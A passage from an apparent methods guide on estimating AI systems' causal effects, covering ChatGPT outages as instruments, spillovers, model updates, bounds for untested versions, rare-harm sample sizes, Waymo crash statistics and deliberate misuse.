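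Their instrument was the number of seconds ChatGPT was down between a student's first and last submission for a question. If a student worked from 9 to 11 and ChatGPT was down from 9:30 to 10, the instrument was 1,800 seconds. They used a running total of these outages as the instrument for past use. The regressions also adjusted for fixed differences between students and between questions, earlier grades, time taken and similarity to classmates' answers.

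| Effect of submitting code identical to ChatGPT's, on a grade from 0 to 1 | Without the instrument | With the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Grade on the current question | +0.18 | −0.35, not significant |
| Grade on each later question | −0.02 | −0.06 |

The gain on the current question probably disappears because correct programs tend to look alike. A student who solves a problem unaided may write almost the same code as ChatGPT, and the simple regression then attributes the good grade to ChatGPT. The outages avoid this problem because they change similarity for a reason unrelated to whether the student knew the answer.

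The loss on later questions is large. If a student's code were 0.1 more similar to ChatGPT's on each of 30 questions, the running total would be 3 higher and the next grade 0.18 lower, in courses where the average grade was 0.95. Two laboratory experiments in the same paper, with 107 and 69 students, randomised access to ChatGPT during 45 minutes of practice. Neither found a significant effect on overall learning, but both were small and much shorter than the courses.

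### Could an outage affect grades in other ways?

An outage might lower later grades by frustrating students or using up time they had set aside for the next question. It also stops them from asking ChatGPT for explanations, which the similarity score doesn't measure. If explanations help students learn, losing them would partly offset the benefit of copying less. In each case, the true harm from copying would be larger than the estimate.

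Other violations could exaggerate the harm. Students partly determine their own exposure, because someone who leaves a question open overnight can experience far more outage time than someone who finishes in ten minutes. Outage time averaged about 15 minutes per question, but the maximum was over 16 hours, so a few long sessions may account for much of the result. If students put unusual effort into those sessions, that effort might improve their later performance. Lehmann and colleagues control for time taken, but they assume its effect is linear, and an outage can itself make a question take longer.

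In an outage, classmates lose ChatGPT at the same time. If they respond by working through problems together, they may learn more than they would have by working alone without ChatGPT, and this gain would be wrongly included in the estimated benefit of copying less. Adjusting for similarity between classmates' answers doesn't reliably remove this error, because the outage may also have changed how similar their answers are.

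The study makes it more plausible that copying ChatGPT's code harmed later learning, but the estimate of 0.06 is much less certain. That estimate applies only to students whose copying fell during outages, which excludes those who never copied and those who put off their work until ChatGPT returned.

### Why outages are becoming weaker instruments

ChatGPT was the main chatbot available during those courses. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) used 21 full ChatGPT outages from 2023 and 2024 to study small investors, partly because ChatGPT accounted for 77% of traffic to generative AI services. By the end of May 2026, its share of users, a somewhat different measure, was down to 46.4% (PYMNTS, *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*, 2026).

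Many people now have another chatbot they can use during an outage. About half of American adults used a chatbot in February 2026 (Pew Research Center, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026). In the same survey, the shares using each of seven chatbots add up to 116% of adults (Pew Research Center, *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*, 2026), so the average user had more than two. Some businesses may not notice an outage at all, because software can automatically pass a conversation to another company's model when the first one fails. *ContinuityBench* (2026) tests this kind of software.

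This makes a small violation of the exclusion condition much more damaging. Suppose AI use lowers a student's test score by five points, and an outage also lowers everyone's score by 0.2 points through frustration. The table compares the case where nobody switches to another chatbot with the case where nine in ten affected students do.

| | Nobody switches | Nine in ten switch |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AI use during the outage | 40 percentage points | 4 percentage points |
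| Change in the average score | 0.40 × 5 − 0.2 = +1.8 | 0.04 × 5 − 0.2 = 0 |
| Estimated harm from AI use | 1.8 / 0.40 = 4.5 points | 0 / 0.04 = 0 points |

The frustration is equally mild in both columns, but it hides the whole effect in the second. The error equals the direct effect of the outage divided by the change in use, here 0.2 / 0.04 = 5 points. *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (2023) warns that weak instruments and violations of the other conditions make each other worse in this way. Recording only ChatGPT use would make the instrument look strong again, but the estimate would then mostly reflect how ChatGPT compares with its rivals.

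Outages are common. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) reports that days of high disruption across AI platforms rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Outages that leave users without an alternative AI system are much rarer. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had problems at the same time on 3 September 2026, but a single day provides little data.

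### Measuring the strength of an instrument

The regression of use on the instrument is called the first stage, and its F statistic tests whether the instrument changes use. With one instrument, F is the squared ratio of the estimated change in use to its standard error. For Alibaba's offer this is (0.254 / 0.007)², or about 1,300. Under a common rule of thumb, described in *Weak Instrumental Variables* (2021), an F below 10 is a sign that the estimate is biased and its confidence interval unreliable. A stricter threshold of 16.38, for a single instrument, is meant to keep the actual false positive rate of a nominal 5% test from exceeding 10%. *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV* (2020) shows that abandoning studies whose F is too low makes the excess of false positives worse among those that remain.

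The p-values that Lehmann and colleagues report for their two outage measures imply F statistics of roughly 8 and 10. They report F statistics of 13.91 and 5.60, but don't make clear whether these test the outages alone. With either pair of figures, the instruments are close to or below the usual threshold for a strong instrument, which is another reason to be cautious about the estimated size of the harm.

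A high F statistic doesn't show that the exclusion condition holds. In simulations for *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), larger samples reduced the bias from weak instruments but not the bias from exclusion violations, and the F statistic couldn't be used to distinguish the two problems. Even with an F of 100 and 10,000 observations, the chance of detecting a small effect never exceeded about 19%.

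A more useful check on exclusion is to look for an effect among people whose AI use the instrument can't change. If ChatGPT outages appear to affect the grades of students who never use AI, something other than AI use must be responsible. The test of Alibaba's agents who never used a suggestion works the same way. Finding no effect is weaker evidence that exclusion holds, because the group may be too small to reveal one and outages may frustrate only people who rely on ChatGPT.

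### Using an algorithm's own decisions

Software that decides whom to treat can also supply an instrument. Suppose a hospital's algorithm recommends a follow-up call from a nurse for 80% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk patients, choosing at random within each group. Without a call, 30% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk patients return to hospital. If each group has 100 patients and the calls do nothing, 26% of patients with a recommendation return, compared with 14% of those without one. The calls look harmful because the algorithm recommends them mostly for sicker patients. A comparison between patients who had the same probability of a recommendation correctly shows no effect.

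Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, extend this idea to algorithms that make no random choices. As in regression discontinuity, they compare patients just on either side of the boundary for a call. Writing A(x) for the probability that the algorithm recommends treatment for someone with characteristics x, they calculate

p(x) = average of A(x*) over all x* within a small distance δ of x

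The researcher takes each real patient and simulates many patients with slightly different characteristics. Running the algorithm on all of them gives p(x), the share that it recommends for a call. If p(x) is 0 or 1, all similar patients get the same recommendation, so the researcher has no comparison to make and drops that patient. For the rest, the recommendation serves as an instrument for getting a call, with p(x) as a control. A single cutoff is a special case, but the method also works when an algorithm combines dozens of characteristics and its boundary is too complicated to draw.

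Narita and Yata applied the method to the formula that decided which American hospitals could get extra relief money during the COVID-19 pandemic. Eligibility raised funding by about $14 million on average. A simple regression suggested that each extra $1 million allowed a hospital to take 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. Using eligibility as an instrument without controlling for p(x) reduced the estimate to 3.25. With the control, the estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients. They conclude that the money had little or no effect on hospital activity.

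Researchers need the exact algorithm and all its inputs, which a developer may have but outsiders usually don't. The recommendation must also affect the outcome only through the treatment. This assumption fails if a nurse who sees the flag phones the patient and also checks their medicines. Like a regression discontinuity estimate, the result leaves out patients far from the boundary, such as very sick patients whom the algorithm always flags.

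A similar approach might work for a chatbot that sometimes suggests a helpline. A developer could rerun a conversation 100 times, and if 30 of the replies suggest the helpline, the probability of a suggestion is about 0.3. Among users with similar probabilities, whether the suggestion appeared would be close to random. But replies that suggest a helpline may also be kinder or more cautious, so the developer would be measuring the effect of the whole reply. To isolate the effect of the suggestion, the developer would have to add it at random and keep the rest of the reply the same.

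## Spillovers, outside AI use and models that change mid-study

Even when a lottery for chatbot access makes two groups of students alike at the start, the comparison group may use another chatbot or pick up AI-written notes from friends, and the developer may change the product halfway through the study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists these threats to trials as contamination, interference and model version drift. They are often worse in quasi-experiments, because the researcher usually starts after the events being studied and can't block websites or freeze a model.

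### Outside AI use

Suppose using a chatbot raises loneliness by five points. A university gives one group of students access, and 80% of them use it. In the comparison group, 50% use a rival chatbot that has the same effect. Then

measured difference = (0.80 − 0.50) × 5 = 1.5 points

This is a correct estimate of the effect of offering access when half the students would have used a chatbot anyway, but a poor estimate of how chatbots affect the people who use them. A researcher who has measured use in both groups can divide 1.5 by 0.30, as with an instrument, and recover the five points. Measuring use only among students with access isn't enough, because dividing 1.5 by 0.80 gives only 1.9. A developer that relies on its own logs would make this mistake, since they don't include use of rival chatbots.

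The division also fails if the two chatbots have different effects. If the rival raises loneliness by three points instead of five, the measured difference is 0.80 × 5 − 0.50 × 3 = 2.5 points. Dividing by 0.30 gives 8.3, which is larger than either chatbot's effect on any student. This happens because many students with access would otherwise have used the rival, and the division wrongly attributes the effect of their switch to the students who would otherwise have used nothing.

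Even when the division works, it doesn't restore the lost precision. Without outside use, the measured difference would have been 4 points, and detecting a difference of 1.5 points instead takes about seven times as many people for the same statistical power. Growing outside use can also make a harm appear to fade. If outside use rises from 20% to 60% over a year, the measured difference falls from 3 points to 1, even though the chatbot is just as isolating.

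Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected remedies for outside AI use from the specialists they interviewed for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*. Some monitor the comparison group's use of AI, block websites or lend participants restricted laptops. Others offer an amnesty after the study, so people can admit to using AI without losing their payment or facing another penalty. Some also remove people who broke the rules, although this makes the groups less comparable. Paying people for good results makes a trial more realistic but also gives the comparison group a reason to cheat.

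Someone studying last year's launch can't use most of these remedies and has to estimate outside use from surveys, web traffic or software that detects AI-written text. Dilution is also more damaging without a lottery, because the division magnifies any gap that already existed between the groups, just as it magnified the frustration caused by an outage.

In a trial, people without AI may lose heart because others have it, or work harder to prove they don't need it. Natural experiments have an advantage here, because people in a country that gets a product three months late seldom know they are a comparison group.

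One specialist described a "boiling frog" problem, in which the baseline moves so gradually that nobody notices how far it has gone. Suppose five releases in a row each make users one point lonelier, and each study compares the new release with the one before. If the studies can reliably detect only effects of two points or more, most will find no effect, even though users end up five points lonelier than they would be without any AI. Measuring the full five-point effect requires a comparison group that uses no AI.

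### When AI output reaches people without access

People can feel the effects of an AI system they never touch. Write s for the share of other people who have access, so that Y(1, s) is a person's outcome with access and Y(0, s) the same person's outcome without it. A study run while the share is s measures

E[Y(1, s)] − E[Y(0, s)]

whereas a regulator deciding whether to allow a full launch wants

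E[Y(1, 1)] − E[Y(0, 0)]

Suppose students average 46 on the loneliness scale when nobody has a chatbot. Having one adds three points to a student's score, because the student goes out less. Everyone's score also rises by 2 × s, where s is the share of students with access, because friends with a chatbot phone less often. When half the students have access, those with it score 50 and those without it score 47. The difference is three points, but a full launch would raise the average by five, from 46 to 51. The score of 47 for students without access already includes one point caused by their friends' chatbot use.

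The direction of the bias depends on whether the spillover helps or hurts the comparison group. If programmers with an AI assistant share useful code with colleagues who don't have it, the comparison group improves and the study underestimates the assistant's benefit. If they instead send those colleagues long changes to review, the comparison group slows down and the study overestimates the benefit.

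Competition can make AI appear beneficial when it has no overall benefit. Suppose 200 people apply for 100 jobs, and half of them use AI to write their applications. Employers hire 60 of the AI users and 40 of the others. AI seems to raise the chance of getting a job by 20 percentage points, but if everyone used it, there would still be 100 jobs for 200 people.

Tasks done by the same person can also interfere with each other. METR randomised tasks rather than developers in its trial, and a developer can leave an AI agent working on one task while doing another by hand. In an announcement partly reprinted in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, METR warns that the recorded times are unreliable for developers who run several agents at once.

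### ChatGPT's influence on spoken English

Public conversation is the hardest case because it reaches almost everyone. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked whether people have started to talk like ChatGPT. Comparing users with non-users would miss much of the answer, since someone who has never opened ChatGPT can pick up its vocabulary from a podcast. They compared words instead of people, so a word's spread from one speaker to another is part of the effect they want to measure.

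They had GPT models edit texts written by humans and scored each word by how much more often it appeared after editing, with "delve" scoring highest. They then transcribed podcasts, kept 824,634 episodes that software classified as unscripted conversation, and calculated the share of episodes each month that contained each word. For each word that ChatGPT uses unusually often, they built a synthetic control from other words whose use had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release.

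In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was about 44% above its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after the release, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. None of 100 placebo words showed as unusual a change in the same analysis. Of the 36 words with the highest scores, 28 became more common relative to their controls, 13 of them clearly so.

Yakura and colleagues call the absence of interference "the binding assumption" of their design, because ChatGPT may have changed how people use every word, including the control words. For each treated word, they used as controls only words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and they left out the 20 words closest in meaning. People who say "delve" may be saying it instead of "explore", so using "explore" as a control would count that switch twice.

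Dropping both precautions gave a similar pattern, so switching between synonyms probably matters little. This result doesn't rule out a shift in the whole vocabulary, though. If ChatGPT also made the control words 10% more common, the true rise in "delve" was 58%, and if it made them 5% less common, the true rise was 37%. Yakura and colleagues argue that the gap between "delve" and the control words would still reflect ChatGPT's preferences, which seems right. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT changed which words people choose, but it doesn't measure how much ChatGPT changed spoken English overall.

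They also ran an experiment that needs no control words, in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 had noticed anything about its vocabulary. This makes it more plausible that ChatGPT caused the change in podcasts, although it doesn't show that people who pick up a word for a few minutes would keep using it for a year.

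### Treating whole groups

When effects spread mostly between people who know each other, a developer can give access to everyone in a group or to no one. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) explains that this works best when people have many ties inside their group and few outside it. Some companies use software to find such groups in their users' social networks, and a university can use halls of residence.

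In the loneliness example, suppose students have friends only in their own hall. Halls with the chatbot then average 51 and halls without it average 46, so the measured difference is the full five points. If half of each student's friends live elsewhere and half the halls have access, the measured difference is four points, which is still closer to the full effect than the three points from choosing students individually. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) gives the general principle that a design is safer when people in the study are exposed to about as much of the product as they would be after a full launch.

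The cost is precision, because students in the same hall resemble each other. If each hall has m students and ρ is the correlation between two students in the same hall, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 50 students per hall and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 3.45. Two thousand students in 40 halls then give about as much statistical precision as 580 students chosen individually.

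Treating whole halls gives the total effect but doesn't separate the harm from having a chatbot from the harm of having friends with one. For that, the university can vary the share of students with access from hall to hall. Statisticians call this a randomised saturation design, and *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) deals with how to test for effects in one. The example would give these averages:

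| Share of the hall with access | Students without access | Students with access |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46 | |
| 25% | 46.5 | 49.5 |
| 75% | 47.5 | 50.5 |
| 100% | | 51 |

Comparing students with and without access in any mixed hall gives a difference of three points. The column for students without access shows the spillover, which reaches 1.5 points in halls where three-quarters of the other students have a chatbot. But with 40 halls, there are only ten at each level, so the comparison between halls with full access and halls with none has twice the variance it would have if the university had divided all 40 between those two levels.

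Without a lottery, the share of people using AI depends on other differences between places. A city where three-quarters of people use a chatbot probably has younger residents and more technology firms than one where a quarter do, so those differences, rather than spillovers, could explain a gap between non-users in the two cities. No way of grouping people helps when an effect reaches the whole country at once, such as a change in the language or the national job market.

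### Systems that change during the study

The word "delve" also shows how quickly an estimate can go out of date. When GPT-3.5 edited research abstracts, it raised the odds that an abstract contained "delve" about 380-fold. GPT-4o raised them about 40-fold, and GPT-5 lowered them by around 30%. In a sample of podcasts on all subjects, spoken use of "delve" also fell to 35% below its synthetic control in the last six months of the data (interval 7% to 57% below). The new models may explain part of this, but Yakura and colleagues think people also began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing. Someone who used the 2024 estimate to predict the effect of the next few models would have got the direction wrong.

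With "delve", the change is visible in the model's output, and the company announced each new model. Many changes are smaller and go unannounced. A developer can rewrite the hidden instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, or tighten a safety filter, without changing the product's name. One specialist told Paskov and colleagues that a publicly available model began refusing many more requests while the specialist's team was still designing a cybersecurity study. The team no longer had access to the earlier version.

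If an update reaches everyone on the same day during a trial, the comparison is still fair, but the result averages the effects of the old and new versions. Suppose a chatbot raises loneliness by one point a month for two months, then by four points in the third month, after an update. The average monthly effect is two points, which is not the effect of either version. A researcher who knows the date of the update can estimate the effects for the two periods separately. If different users have different versions at the same time, a single average may hide that some of them had a much more harmful product.

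If a model changes a week after launch, the effect of the update can look like a delayed effect of the launch. If users pick their own version, self-selection also biases comparisons between versions. Updates to other models can affect the comparison group, for example if a free rival gets much better halfway through the study and people without the study's chatbot start using the rival.

Trials usually deal with model changes by fixing the version. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee a stable version for the length of a study, label every model and configuration, and let researchers use old versions in a secure environment. Researchers studying a live product have to use whatever version the developer is running, so the next best thing is a dated record of every change, including changes to instructions and filters.

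### Bounding the effect of an untested version

Developers can't run a new trial for every update, but old data may at least limit what the next version could do. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, show how to calculate such limits for systems that give a definite output, such as an alert or a diagnosis. They start from a trial that randomly assigned hospitals to one or more versions of a model, or to no model, and make four main assumptions:

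- A model affects a patient only through its output for that patient and through its overall performance, which determines how far staff trust it.
- The same output from a better-performing model never leads to a worse outcome.
- When the model gives a neutral output, such as no alert, staff act as they would without it.
- The outcome has a known minimum and maximum.

Suppose a hospital wants to replace its alert with a new version that performs equally well but flags more patients. The outcome is the share of patients who recover without intensive care.

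| Patients | Share of all patients | Recovered in the trial | Possible range with the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version raises an alert | 70% | 95% | 95% |
| Both versions raise an alert | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Only the new version raises an alert | 10% | 88%, without an alert | 0% to 100% |

The overall recovery rate with the new version is therefore between 82.5% and 92.5%. With the old version it was 91.3%, so the new one could be slightly better or much worse. All the uncertainty comes from the 10% of patients who get an alert that nobody like them got in the trial. If the new version also performed better than the old one, the 80% in the second row would become a minimum, and the range would widen.

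Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, narrow the range of possible effects by using information about which alerts were right. They assume that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one would have. Researchers must know each patient's true status, at least afterwards, and the prediction must not have changed it.

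Suppose half of the newly flagged patients were getting worse, and that 80% of them recovered in the trial without an alert, compared with 96% of the other half. With correct alerts, at least 80% of the first half would recover, and with false alarms, at most 96% of the second half would. The range for the overall recovery rate then shrinks to between 86.5% and 92.3%, which still includes the old version's 91.3% because the method puts no limit on how much harm a false alarm might do.

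Zhang and colleagues also replace the assumption that better performance always helps. They assume instead that it improves outcomes when a prediction is correct and worsens them when it is incorrect, because if doctors trust an accurate model more, they will also follow it more often when it is wrong.

They tested both methods on simulated alerts to judges about defendants who might miss a court date, using real defendants' characteristics and risk scores. The outcome runs from 0 to 1 and combines whether the defendant appears in court with a small penalty for requiring bail.

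| New system | True average outcome | Bounds from Zhang and colleagues | Width | Width using Chen and Oberst's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk score, lower cutoff for an alert | 0.726 | 0.430 to 0.761 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| New risk score | 0.728 | 0.616 to 0.737 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| First system, few alerts, no earlier trial | 0.696 | 0.624 to 0.764 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| First system, many alerts, no earlier trial | 0.695 | 0.349 to 0.803 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

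The bounds are widest when the new system raises many alerts that have no precedent, as in the first row, where the share of defendants with an alert rises from 28% to 80%. The newer method is a clear improvement, but even its narrowest bounds are 0.12 wide, while the true averages in the first two rows differ by only 0.002. A developer could use bounds like these to rule out a disaster, but not to choose which of two similar versions to release. The simulation also assumes that judges respond more to a more precise system, so it can't show whether real judges do.

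The last two rows are the most relevant to quasi-experiments, because they use only data from before any AI system was in place. Outside a simulation, courts and defendants may have changed since then, which is the usual weakness of a before-and-after comparison. A trial also lets researchers check some of the assumptions. If two versions give the same correct output for the same kind of patient and patients do worse with the better-performing version, the assumption about performance is false. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend including several versions in one trial. They also warn against simply choosing the most accurate one. In their simulation, the most accurate alert did less good than a less accurate one, because it flagged patients whom doctors were already watching.

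Neither method transfers easily to a chatbot. An alert has two possible values, so most of a new version's outputs will have a precedent. A chatbot's replies are nearly all new, and a conversation about loneliness has no correct answer to check them against. A researcher could sort replies into a few types, such as those that encourage the user to call a friend and those that don't. The bounds would then hold only if replies of the same type had the same effect. A warmer or more flattering version could break that assumption without changing how often it gave each type of reply.

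## Rare, delayed and deliberate harms

All of these designs depend on counting outcomes, so they work badly when an outcome is rare. Suppose 1 in 100,000 people a year has a particular kind of psychotic episode, and access to a chatbot doubles the risk. In a year-long study with 100,000 people in each group, researchers should expect two cases with the chatbot and one without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

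### How many people a study needs

Write p₀ for the risk without the chatbot, p₁ for the risk with it, and n for the number of people in each group. The difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of

SE = √([p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n)

A difference is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of studies to get that far, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.80 in total. Setting p₁ − p₀ equal to 2.80 × SE and solving for n gives

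n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

With risks this small, 1 − p₀ and 1 − p₁ are practically 1, so detecting a doubling takes 7.84 × 0.00003 / 0.00001², or about 2.35 million people per group. Detecting a 10% rise takes 7.84 × 0.000021 / 0.000001², or about 165 million per group.

These best-case figures assume that everyone with access uses the chatbot, that hospitals record every case and that one person's risk is unrelated to their neighbours'. The table shows how many people each group needs when one condition at a time gets worse.

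| Study | To detect a doubling | To detect a 10% rise |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 2.35 million | 165 million |
| Difference-in-differences with one year before launch and one after | 3.9 million | 321 million |
| Access by region, a million people in each | 4.7 million | 330 million |
| Only 20% of people with access use the chatbot | 43 million | 4 billion |

Difference-in-differences needs more people because it adds the noise of two earlier counts. The regional row uses the same clustering formula as the halls of residence, with a correlation of one in a million. For an outcome this rare, even this correlation means that true regional risks have a standard deviation of about a third of their average. The 4.7 million people would make up only about five regions per group, too few for the usual standard errors to be reliable.

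Low use is the biggest obstacle to detecting these harms. If a fifth of people use the chatbot and their risk doubles, the risk in the whole group rises by only 20%. If users' risk rises by 10%, the group's rises by 2%, and detecting that would take two groups of four billion people, which is nearly everyone alive. Comparing users with non-users would take fewer people but would bring back self-selection.

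### When nothing has happened yet

A small first wave will often end with no cases. If each of n people has a risk of p, the chance that none of them is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so a wave with no cases is compatible with any risk up to about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

After 10,000 users without a case, the risk could still be 3 in 10,000. That risk would produce 30,000 cases in a release to 100 million people. The rule is most useful for harms that someone can trace to the system in each case, such as a crash involving a driverless car.

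Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would need about 275 million miles without a single death to show that its rate was no higher. Since no fleet will be perfect, Kalra and Paddock also worked out the miles needed when some crashes happen:

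| What the miles would show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no events occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

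All of these are minimums, because the calculation treats the human rate as exactly known.

### What Waymo's miles can settle

The robotaxi company Waymo has driven far enough to settle some of these questions. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The approximate counts below follow from the percentages Waymo publishes.

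| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Chance is very unlikely to explain any of these gaps. Even for serious injuries, where Waymo's count is only three, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%.

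Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to judge deaths separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, and even a record with no deaths over that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed. Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes, though they were not necessarily at fault. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) describes a man in Dallas who hit a Waymo in the opposite lane after a car had hit him.

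Waymo may need fewer than 11 billion miles, because that figure assumes a modest improvement. If its cars reduce deaths by 82% as well, about 435 million miles would give it nearly an 80% chance of showing a death rate below the national average.

None of this evidence comes from a staged launch. Waymo compares its crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The comparison depends on human drivers crashing at the benchmark rate on the trips Waymo makes. They might not, because the benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, and human drivers leave many crashes unreported. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and scales up the benchmark to match. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The airbag figure doesn't use the adjustment.

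*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The institute reviewed crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Its overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small. A confounder could explain the injury results only if it made human driving look about five times as dangerous as it is, which is hard to believe.

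Other companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data but can't show whether a company's vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers do.

Waymo launched in stages, in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. But a difference-in-differences study of each city's total injuries would find nothing, because human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the places and years that IIHS studied, or 4,400 miles for every mile Waymo drove. Streetsblog (2026), an advocacy news site, points out that pedestrian deaths in Phoenix rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023. Waymo's share of the traffic was so small that it could have had almost no effect on that total in either direction.

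The benchmark comparison also leaves out trips that people would otherwise have made by bus, or not at all. Waymo's cars have 18% of the human injury crash rate, so the service would increase crashes if fewer than 18 of every 100 Waymo miles replaced human driving. Waymo mistakenly argues that this could happen only if total driving rose by more than 80%. More than 18 of every 100 miles probably do replace human driving, but that is a guess about passengers' behaviour that the crash data can't confirm.

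The 82% figure covers only surface streets, so it doesn't help determine whether California was right to bar Waymo from freeways in November 2026. It also combines many versions of the software, and Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that constant changes make firm conclusions difficult. Waymo pools the versions because splitting the miles would reduce statistical power. A version that drove 20 million miles would have only 0.2 expected deaths at the national rate, and Waymo would replace it long before anyone could use deaths to judge its safety.

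### Harms that take years

A one-month gap between waves is too short to reveal a harm that takes two years to appear, even if the study runs longer. Suppose a chatbot erodes people's friendships, raising their loneliness scores by half a point a month, or 12 points over two years. Once both waves have access, the first has always had one more month of use, so their scores differ by only half a point. Detecting that difference takes 24² = 576 times as many people as detecting the full 12 points.

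Researchers who can't wait often use an early indicator, which is something they can measure soon in place of the final outcome. Doctors use blood pressure in this way when they are really interested in strokes. For a chatbot, the indicator might be loneliness after a month, and the outcome loneliness after two years. Writing S for the indicator, the condition it must meet is

E[Y | S, D = 1] = E[Y | S, D = 0]

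People with the same indicator score should have the same average final outcome with or without the treatment. A strong correlation between the indicator and the outcome doesn't guarantee this, because the treatment may also affect the outcome in ways the indicator doesn't capture.

Suppose earlier surveys show that people who are one point less lonely after a month are 0.8 points less lonely after two years. A chatbot comforts its users and lowers their loneliness scores by three points in the first month, so researchers predict a long-term benefit of 2.4 points. But users also spend fewer evenings with friends, which adds five points over two years, so they end up 2.6 points lonelier than they would have been without the chatbot. The researchers would have had some warning if they had thought in advance to record how often people saw their friends.

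Minor collisions are an appealing indicator of driverless-car safety because they are much more common than severe ones. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covered only 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board, but that was enough to detect moderate or large differences in minor collisions. However, improvements can vary by crash type. In the 2026 data, Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, so using rear-end crashes as the indicator would have underestimated the benefit.

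An indicator can also hide a harm. Waymo warns against counting serious injuries without deaths, because a system that killed people instead of injuring them would then look safe. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers have 90 crashes with serious injuries and 10 with deaths, while an automated fleet has 30 of each. Waymo therefore counts both together, which helps, but in this example the total would still fall from 100 to 60 even though deaths had tripled.

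### Deliberate misuse

Malicious users are rare too, and they choose when and where to act. Suppose 1 user in 100,000 would use a model to attack a hospital's computers. A first wave of 10,000 randomly chosen users has about a 90% chance of including no such person, while a release to 100 million people would include about 1,000. A developer should therefore expect to see no such attacks in the first wave, even if the full release would lead to serious harm.

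The first users in Project Glasswing and the GPT-5.6 Sol preview were trusted partners, who were unlikely to attack anyone. If none of them misused the models, that is evidence about trusted partners, and the rule of three can't extend it to the public because it only works if later users resemble the first. Even if GPT-5.6's roughly 20 preview customers had been a random sample, finding no misuse among them would be compatible with a misuse rate of up to 14%.

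Attackers also adapt. If someone finds a way around a model's safeguards in the third month and posts it online, misuse can jump from almost nothing to thousands of cases within days. Data from the first two months would not predict this jump. A patient attacker might also behave well during a preview to keep access.

Releasing a model by region doesn't help much, since attackers and their victims are often in different countries. Suppose a model available only in Canada leads to 30% more cyberattacks, and the attackers pick victims in Canada and Australia alike. Attacks rise by 30% in both countries, so difference-in-differences gives an estimated effect of zero. Comparing attacks by the attackers' locations is also unreliable, because attackers hide their locations and Australians can use the Canadian service through a VPN.

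Misuse in a first wave is much more informative than its absence. If a vetted partner's staff use a model for an attack, or someone steals a partner's login, the developer has good reason to expect worse from the public.

### Catastrophic harm

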